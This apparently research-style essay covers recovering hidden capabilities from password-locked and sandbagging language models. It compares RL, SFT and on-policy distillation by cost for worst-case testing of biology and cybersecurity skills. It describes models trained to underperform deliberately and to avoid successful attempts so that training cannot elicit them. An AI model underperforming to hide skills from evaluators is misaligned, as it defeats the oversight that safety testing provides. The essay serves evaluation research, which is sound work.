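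The other successful method was iterated direct preference optimization (DPO). The model answers each problem twice, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The updated model then produces new pairs of answers. Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and in explaining mistakes, if the locked model didn't start out too bad.

To test how weak a locked model could be before RL failed to recover its capability, the team trained locked models to imitate Pythia models with 7 billion, 1 billion and 400 million parameters, and a source of random text. Imitating a weaker model slowed learning and sometimes prevented it. The model that imitated Pythia 1B rarely found a correct solution in mathematics, and RL recovered much less there than on the programming tasks. The models that imitated random text produced nothing that RL could reinforce.

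Expert iteration depends heavily on the model's starting solve rate. If a model solves 1% of problems, a round of 640 attempts yields about six correct answers. Randomly chosen wrong answers fill the other 58 places in the training set, but about 10% of the examples are still correct, ten times the model's own rate. If the model solves only 0.1%, about 53% of rounds contain no correct answer. This is the sparse-reward problem, which in this case hid a skill that the researchers knew the model had.

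Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little SFT could get RL started. They trained locked models on a few answers from Pythia 7B, which was weak but better than the model the locked models had been trained to imitate. RL then often reached high scores in fewer steps. The SFT had to stop before it reached its best validation score. Xiaomi also used SFT before RL, as did Normann and colleagues, both with much better examples.

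The score has to be accurate. In one variation, GPT-3.5 rated the model's code from 1 to 5, replacing the program that tested it. The model learned slightly faster at first, but the share of correct programs eventually fell because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the highest rating to code that didn't work. A weak rubric grader causes the same problem in biology.

The team reported no runs with GRPO and had trouble getting PPO to work. A modern algorithm might recover more of the capability from the same starting point.

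### What later experiments changed

Hofstätter and colleagues extended the comparison in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by testing prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in these tests, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

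Le and colleagues overturned part of that conclusion. Earlier steering methods pushed an internal signal in a chosen direction by a fixed amount, while theirs sets the signal to the value it has when the model performs well. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also worked on three code-specialised models but was fragile on a general one. It failed on models locked with circuit-breaking, a different kind of lock that redirects the internal signals at every step.

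I doubt this makes fine-tuning unnecessary for evaluators. The method needs recordings of the model performing well, which the researchers got from the password-locked models by using the password. Someone testing a real model would first have to find another way to make it perform well.

SFT has also recovered hidden capabilities in larger models. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic locked two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one to underperform on many tasks and the other only on CTFs. Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully recovered performance on that task in both models.

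On the CTFs, training recovered more than the lock had hidden. The password raised the second model's score by 13 percentage points, but training on the single demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270% by the formula above. The demonstration may have taught the model a better way to work with the tools. Some of the excess may also be luck, because the researchers trained for many passes and reported whichever version scored highest on the test. Either way, the score with the password is a level the evaluator knows the model can reach, and training can take the model past it.

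Taylor and colleagues also found limits that the 2024 experiments had missed. Training the CTF-locked model on other tasks did not restore its CTF skill, so recovery may not transfer between tasks as easily with a narrow lock as it did between branches of mathematics. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the locked skills and mostly lowered their scores. Evaluators should therefore not assume that an open-weight model performs at its full ability once its refusals are removed.

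In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid making successful attempts at certain tasks, including biology questions in a setting modelled on OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. RL failed to recover the skill in the strongly locked models, while SFT on correct examples restored it quickly. So Greenblatt and colleagues' RL results depended on how their locked models behaved, as well as how often those models succeeded. There is no sign that gpt-oss avoided good attempts in this way, but a flat RL curve cannot rule it out.

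### Whether locked skills are unusually easy to recover

A skill that researchers have deliberately locked may be easier to recover than one the model never learned well. Locking trains the model to give good answers whenever it sees the password, so the skill is already there and needs only a new trigger. Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes to a model, and more fine-tuning can undo them. In an ordinary model, the knowledge needed for a hard biology question may be scattered and half-learned, with no trained answer to recover.

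Some locks may have been fragile. On two of the four tasks, training a locked model on a few of the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised its score, although those answers contained no extra skill. Greenblatt and colleagues call this effect spurious, and it was too small to explain most of the recovery from good demonstrations.

Another experiment tested how much the method of locking mattered, using small models trained from scratch on a toy task, applying a sequence of simple functions to a list of digits. Some learned the task first and were locked afterwards, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same level, but the number was still small. This partly answers the worry about shallow changes, but not the one about half-learned skills, because these models also practised correct answers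 with the password.

Another reply is that an easy test is still useful when a method fails it. If RL cannot recover a skill that is certainly present and well rehearsed, then its failure to improve a real model's score is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on locked models is weak evidence about harder cases, because prompting and further training recover the hidden capabilities so easily. For worst-case testing, the RL failures are therefore more informative than the SFT successes.

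Roger and Greenblatt, discussing their results on the Alignment Forum, think capabilities could be either harder or easier to elicit from ordinary models than from password-locked ones. Good answers are probably less prominent in a model without a password lock, which would make them harder to elicit. But such a model hasn't been trained to hide them, so a few good demonstrations might have effects far beyond the tasks they cover.

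A model with a hidden skill and a model without it can have identical scores before training, but how quickly each improves during training can help an evaluator tell them apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a skill, which may take very little data, from teaching one, which takes more. If five demonstrations raise a model's score from 10% to 40%, the model probably had most of the skill already. If the score rises by a point or two per thousand examples, the model is more likely learning something new.

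After OpenAI's training, gpt-oss's score on the long biology questions rose from zero, which resembles the unlocking of a password-locked model. In cybersecurity, SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts did not help, which suggests that gpt-oss lacked the skill rather than merely failing to show it. This inference is tentative, because models recover less capability from demonstrations they find hard to imitate.

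Greenblatt and colleagues designed password-locked models to test whether training finds what the right prompt would have revealed. Experiments with these models cannot measure how much an attacker could add to a model by teaching it new skills. They also exclude gains from tools and from very large training runs, both of which an attacker with a seven-figure budget could pursue.

### Choosing between demonstrations and RL

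An evaluator who has good demonstrations of the task should start with them. A few are often enough to reveal a skill the model already has, and in the 2024 experiments a typical SFT run took about a third as much computing time as an RL run. The demonstrations should come from the same kind of task as the test and be at least as good as the performance the evaluator hopes to find. CTFs often have published solutions that meet this standard. In biology, experts may have to write the demonstrations, and none exist for work that no expert can yet do.

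RL needs only a reliable way to score attempts and a model that sometimes succeeds, so it can go beyond the best available demonstration. If the starting solve rate is close to zero, easier tasks or a short round of SFT on imperfect examples may give RL enough successes to learn from. If a few good demonstrations raise the score where RL alone did not, RL had failed to elicit a skill the model already had.

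## Reinforcement learning and supervised training compared by cost

An attacker with a limited budget would choose whichever kind of training buys more capability for the money, so testers estimating the worst case should try to do the same. Published studies rarely show which kind that is, because most report how much each method raised a score but not the method's full cost.

### What to count

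Two training runs have a similar cost if they start from the same model and whoever pays for them spends about the same in total. The total has six main parts:

| Cost | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Experts' time, or access to a stronger model | None, unless SFT comes first |
| Practice environments | Only to collect or check demonstrations | For every task |
| The model's own attempts | None | Many per task, with new ones as the model changes |
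| Grading | At most one check per demonstration | A score for every attempt |
| Parameter updates | On the demonstrations, often in several passes | On the attempts, including failures |
| Tuning runs | Trials of different settings | The same, but each trial usually costs more |

Filtered imitation of a model's own successes combines the two columns, since it also requires attempts and a checker.

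The ranking can change with what the person paying already has. In the privilege-escalation study by Normann and colleagues, SFT cost $15 and added 38.4 points, while RL cost $106 and added 14.1. SFT therefore looks about 19 times cheaper per point. But the $15 leaves out the cost of the 2,000 example attempts, which came from a larger open-weight model. If experts had written those examples at $10 each, SFT would have cost about $20,000, or more than $500 per point, and RL would have been far cheaper. (Costs per point also flatter SFT here, because it came first and made the easier gains.)

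Counting only the parameter updates also distorts the comparison. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger model, of which 43.8% (about $1.14 million) went on attempts, 43.5% (about $1.13 million) on updates and 12.7% (about $0.33 million) on grading. Counting only the updates would leave out more than half of that cost, but little of the cost of SFT on examples that somebody else has published.

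Even the $2.6 million appears to cover only a single run, excluding the cost of building environments and running earlier trials. In one trial, the component that distributes work among the model's sub-networks drifted so badly within 20 steps that the busiest sub-network in one layer handled 16 times the average load. Xiaomi froze that component in the final run. An attacker without Xiaomi's experience would probably pay for more such failures.

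Within RL, running the model, updating it and grading its attempts all draw on the same compute budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a larger model uses more compute per token, which leaves room for fewer attempts and updates. Grading with a language model also uses compute that a simple program would leave for training. With the same budget, a model therefore gets less practice from RL on biology rubrics than from RL on CTFs, unless the biology attempts are much shorter.

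### How much a model learns from one attempt

SFT is usually considered efficient because every token of a demonstration gives the model something to learn from. A token the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a token with probability one half carries 1 bit, and a solution of 500 such tokens carries 500 bits.

An RL attempt with a pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most 1 bit, however long the attempt was. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

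H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because failure is then almost certain. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* likewise contrasts RL, which provides a roughly constant amount of information per attempt, with training on a teacher's tokens, which provides more information as the text gets longer.

The contrast is extreme for long tasks. Xiaomi's attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and each training step used about 25,000 attempts, or around 3 billion tokens. If every reward had been pass or fail, a step would have supplied at most 25,000 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. Some of Xiaomi's rewards were more detailed, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

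*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) argues that most of the information in a demonstration is irrelevant to the task. A worked solution to a word problem also contains its author's phrasing, layout and order of steps, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it. RL keeps reinforcing the habits that help the model succeed, while phrasing that makes no difference appears equally often in good and bad attempts, so its effect averages out.

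To test this, they limited how much the model could change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on school-level mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). RL raised its score from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it from 76% to 83%. With 120 adjustable numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million adjustable numbers.

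The experiment shows that a useful RL update can be tiny, but it does not show that finding one takes little compute. In the RL runs, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts in all. The 15-point gain may also overstate what the model learned about mathematics. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on the same test without training, so a different prompt or answer format might account for much of the gain. The SFT examples also did not come from the model itself, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on a model's own outputs might give different results.

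The two arguments apply to different needs. A 26-byte change is too small to hold new facts about cell culture, but it may be enough to make a model more careful or persistent.

### Comparisons with the same questions or passes

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with filtered imitation on arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a range of whole numbers, a few rules for selecting and changing them, and a final operation such as counting those that remain. A program checks the answer. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 puzzles at a time and allowed each method 19,200 attempts. The model made all its attempts before training for filtered imitation, but made new ones at each of 300 steps for GRPO.

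| Training puzzles | Filtered imitation | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Mixed, only those the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The untrained model scored 67.3% on the same test, so filtered imitation barely helped. The last row is slightly unfair to filtered imitation, because only 73 puzzles qualified and it had 14,016 attempts at them, while GRPO still had 19,200 attempts.

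The comparison in the first row favors filtered imitation. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but imitation trained on almost four times as many tokens. Chaudhry also tried nine combinations of settings for imitation on each set of puzzles, but used a single published recipe for GRPO. Counting updates and tuning runs would therefore strengthen the case for GRPO on the easy puzzles. On the mixed puzzles, GRPO trained on about 45% more tokens, so that comparison is less clear.

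One theory is that RL's advantage comes from ignoring questions that are too easy or too hard, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical rewards. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that limiting imitation training to puzzles the model sometimes solved would close most of the gap with GRPO. It closed none of the gap, so the choice of questions was evidently not the main difference.

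How recently the model had made the attempts mattered more. When Chaudhry collected new attempts for imitation in three rounds, imitation's score rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's lead. Chaudhry cites earlier studies in which filtered imitation used new attempts in every round and came close to GRPO. The supply of hard examples probably mattered too. Only 595 of the 7,961 successes in the mixed set came from hard puzzles, where GRPO made most of its gains. Limiting the examples per puzzle, as the CTF-Dojo team did, might have narrowed the gap.

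GRPO became less efficient as training went on. On the mixed puzzles, the share of groups whose attempts all earned the same reward rose from under 30% to between 61% and 70%, so by the end most attempts contributed nothing to training. As in Shao and colleagues' mathematics study, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO versions about 96%.

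*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that combining SFT and RL works better than choosing one. The researchers trained small models on ordinary research questions, such as how a genetic variant leads to a disease. In one experiment, every model made eight passes through the training data, and only the split between SFT and RL changed. On DNA questions about unfamiliar pathways (chains of molecular interactions), one to three passes of SFT followed by RL did best, with about 78% accuracy. SFT alone gave 71% with one starting model and 68% with another, and RL alone also did worse than the combination.

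A pass of RL costs more than a pass of SFT, as Fesser and colleagues acknowledge, because the model must write several answers to each question and those answers must be scored. But spending the difference on more passes of SFT would probably not have closed the gap. In another of their experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar DNA pathways peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to about 68% after 32. New examples worked better. On protein questions, raising the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000 doubled the smallest model's score on unfamiliar species, from 0.11 to 0.22. In a fair comparison with RL, the extra money would therefore go toward new demonstrations for SFT.

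Some of RL's apparent gain can also come from repairing damage that SFT caused. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic card game and tested it with changed card values. Its accuracy peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. RL added 6.4 points to the final SFT version, but stopping SFT at its peak would have given a better result on this test and cost less.

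*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) warns that the best way to split a budget between SFT and RL may change with model size, so results from small models may not apply to large ones. The best split also changes when SFT and RL data cost different amounts. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL is larger when the starting model is better or the demonstrations contain more errors. A larger fine-tuning budget shifts the best split back towards SFT, which helps the model through the early period when RL makes little progress. If this holds for real models, a strong open-weight model should benefit relatively more from RL than the small models in most academic studies.

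### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation takes the attempts from RL and the signal at every token from SFT. The student model makes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student is solving a word problem and writes "multiply" where it should write "add". If the student gave "multiply" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the advantage is log 0.05 − log 0.5 = −2.3, so training makes the word much less likely. If the student gave the next word 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18. In GRPO, both words would get the same advantage.

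On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL when a good teacher model is available. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a competition mathematics test. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

The lab then ran its own version. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model by SFT on 400,000 examples, which gave a score of 60%, and on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. For comparison, it estimated that SFT would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. How much distillation saved depends on the accounting:

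| What the comparison includes | Saving over more SFT |
|---|---|
| Student's training and teacher's scoring, with SFT examples free | 9 times |
| The same in GPU-hours, since scoring runs efficiently in parallel | 18 times |
| The cost of generating the SFT examples as well | 30 times |
| All of that, plus the first 400,000 examples | About 4 times |

The lab reports the first three figures. The fourth follows from its computing estimates, which appear to cover only the training after the first 400,000 examples. Someone starting from the untrained model would also have to train on those examples, which adds the same cost to either method.

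The lab estimated that the Qwen team's RL run used about as much compute as SFT on 2 million examples, but it did not measure the compute for either. RL scored 68%, and the lab extrapolated from a trend that SFT would score about 70%. This is one of the few comparisons of the two methods at similar compute, but it is too rough to show which is better.

None of these figures include the cost of producing the teacher. In another experiment, the lab trained a model with RL and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70, and the lab estimates that copying used 50 to 100 times less compute. The lab itself saved no compute, because it had to run RL first to produce the teacher. But if it published the result, others could transfer the skill with a small fraction of the compute. Copying was probably unusually easy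 here because the teacher and student started from the same model.

This affects which attacks are realistic. An attacker who wants to improve a small model can use a large open-weight model as the teacher, because anyone holding the weights can calculate the probabilities that the method needs. A company selling access to a closed model may not provide those probabilities. The strongest open-weight model has no stronger open-weight teacher, so somebody has to pay for RL or expert demonstrations first.

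### The biology and cybersecurity cases

None of the biology and cybersecurity studies compared reinforcement learning and supervised training at equal total cost. Gains in the table are in percentage points unless otherwise noted. They come from different tests, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Case | Starting model | Source of the signal | Gain from SFT | Gain from RL | Cost matched? |
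|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | gpt-oss-120b | Biology questions and planted errors, with an undisclosed reward | No run reported | Unclear, because refusals and browsing also changed | No |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | gpt-oss-120b | SFT: a precursor of o3. RL: CTFs | None | Slight, possibly chance | No |
| Xiaomi, small model | Qwen3.5-9B | SFT: MiMo's output. RL: crash reports | 25.6 | 15.7, after SFT | No |
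| Privilege escalation | Qwen3 4B | SFT: DeepSeek V4 Flash. RL: a secret file | 38.4 | 14.1, after SFT | No |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | Successes of two open-weight models | 9.9 | Not tested | No RL run |
| Minerva, threat intelligence | Four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | Checkable answers | 8.3 on average | 11.5 on average | Same questions and checkers |
| Rubrics as Rewards, medicine | A 7-billion-parameter model | SFT: expert answers. RL: rubrics | Final score 20.4% | Final score 35.9% | No |
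| Thoth, laboratory protocols | Qwen3-8B | Published protocols | About 10, including earlier training on text | About 8, after SFT | No |
| Password-locked model, writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | SFT: GPT-4's answers. RL: program tests | Nearly all of the hidden skill | Most of the hidden skill | No |
| Fesser and colleagues, DNA | Qwen3-1.7B | SFT: worked reasoning. RL: a task reward | Final score 71% with SFT alone | Final score about 78% with brief SFT, then RL | Same number of passes |

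The Minerva comparison of GRPO with imitation learning on a fixed dataset is the fairest, though RL's lead there is small. The DNA comparison gives both methods the same number of passes but gives RL more compute.

The Xiaomi, privilege-escalation and protocol studies show that RL can bring further gains after SFT, but they don't establish which method is better because none included a model given more SFT instead of RL.

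The remaining comparisons are uneven. The medical study and OpenAI's cybersecurity run gave RL an advantage, while the experiments on password-locked models gave SFT one by supplying it with correct answers. So there is still no fair, cost-matched comparison of RL and SFT for making a strong open-weight model better at hacking or at giving practical laboratory help.

### Whether the method's name matters

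Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the labels SFT and RL matter less than where the candidate answers come from and what signal selects among them. SFT on a stronger model's successes can teach behaviour that the student would otherwise almost never produce, but RL that stays close to the original model may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

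They show this with a standard form of RL that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. If a and b are two possible answers, p gives their probabilities before training, q gives their probabilities after ideal training, and R is the reward, then

log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer, worth 1, on 1% of attempts and a wrong one, worth 0, on the other 99%. With β = 1, ideal training raises the right answer to only 2.7%. With β = 0.2 it reaches 60%, and with β = 0.1 it reaches 99.6%. A large jump in the score can therefore come from an answer that the model already gave occasionally.

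Jiang and colleagues describe SFT as RL in which the answer in the training data gets a reward of 1 divided by the model's current probability of writing it, and every other answer gets nothing. A training answer that the model would almost never write therefore gets a very large weight, which may be one reason why copying another model's style can disrupt behavior that already worked.

The table partly supports Li and Liu. SFT's effect ranged from zero on gpt-oss to 38.4 points on Qwen3 4B, so knowing that a team used SFT does little to predict the result. Differences in the teachers and the practice tasks probably explain most of that range, which fits their argument.

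The medical study allows a more direct check because its researchers also varied the reward while keeping RL. Replacing a plain 1-to-10 rating with a rubric based on a reference answer raised the final score by 12 points. RL with the plain rating, the weakest form of RL in the study, beat SFT by only 3.5 points, so improving the reward made more than three times as much difference as switching from SFT to that form of RL.

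RL keeps some of its advantage over SFT when both use the same questions and checker. GRPO beat fixed-set imitation by 3.2 points in Minerva and filtered imitation by 8 to 11 points on Chaudhry's puzzles. Li and Liu could reasonably reply that GRPO still had a different source, because it used fresh attempts, and a different signal, because it learned from failures. But that reply makes their view hard to refute, since those two differences are most of what distinguishes RL from SFT in practice.

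Their argument is more useful for choosing a baseline for RL. They recommend comparing RL with SFT on answers that a reward or checker has selected, rather than with SFT on ordinary demonstrations. For gpt-oss, one such baseline would have been to fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at all 264 challenges, generating new attempts in each round. OpenAI's SFT run does not show whether this simpler method would have matched RL.
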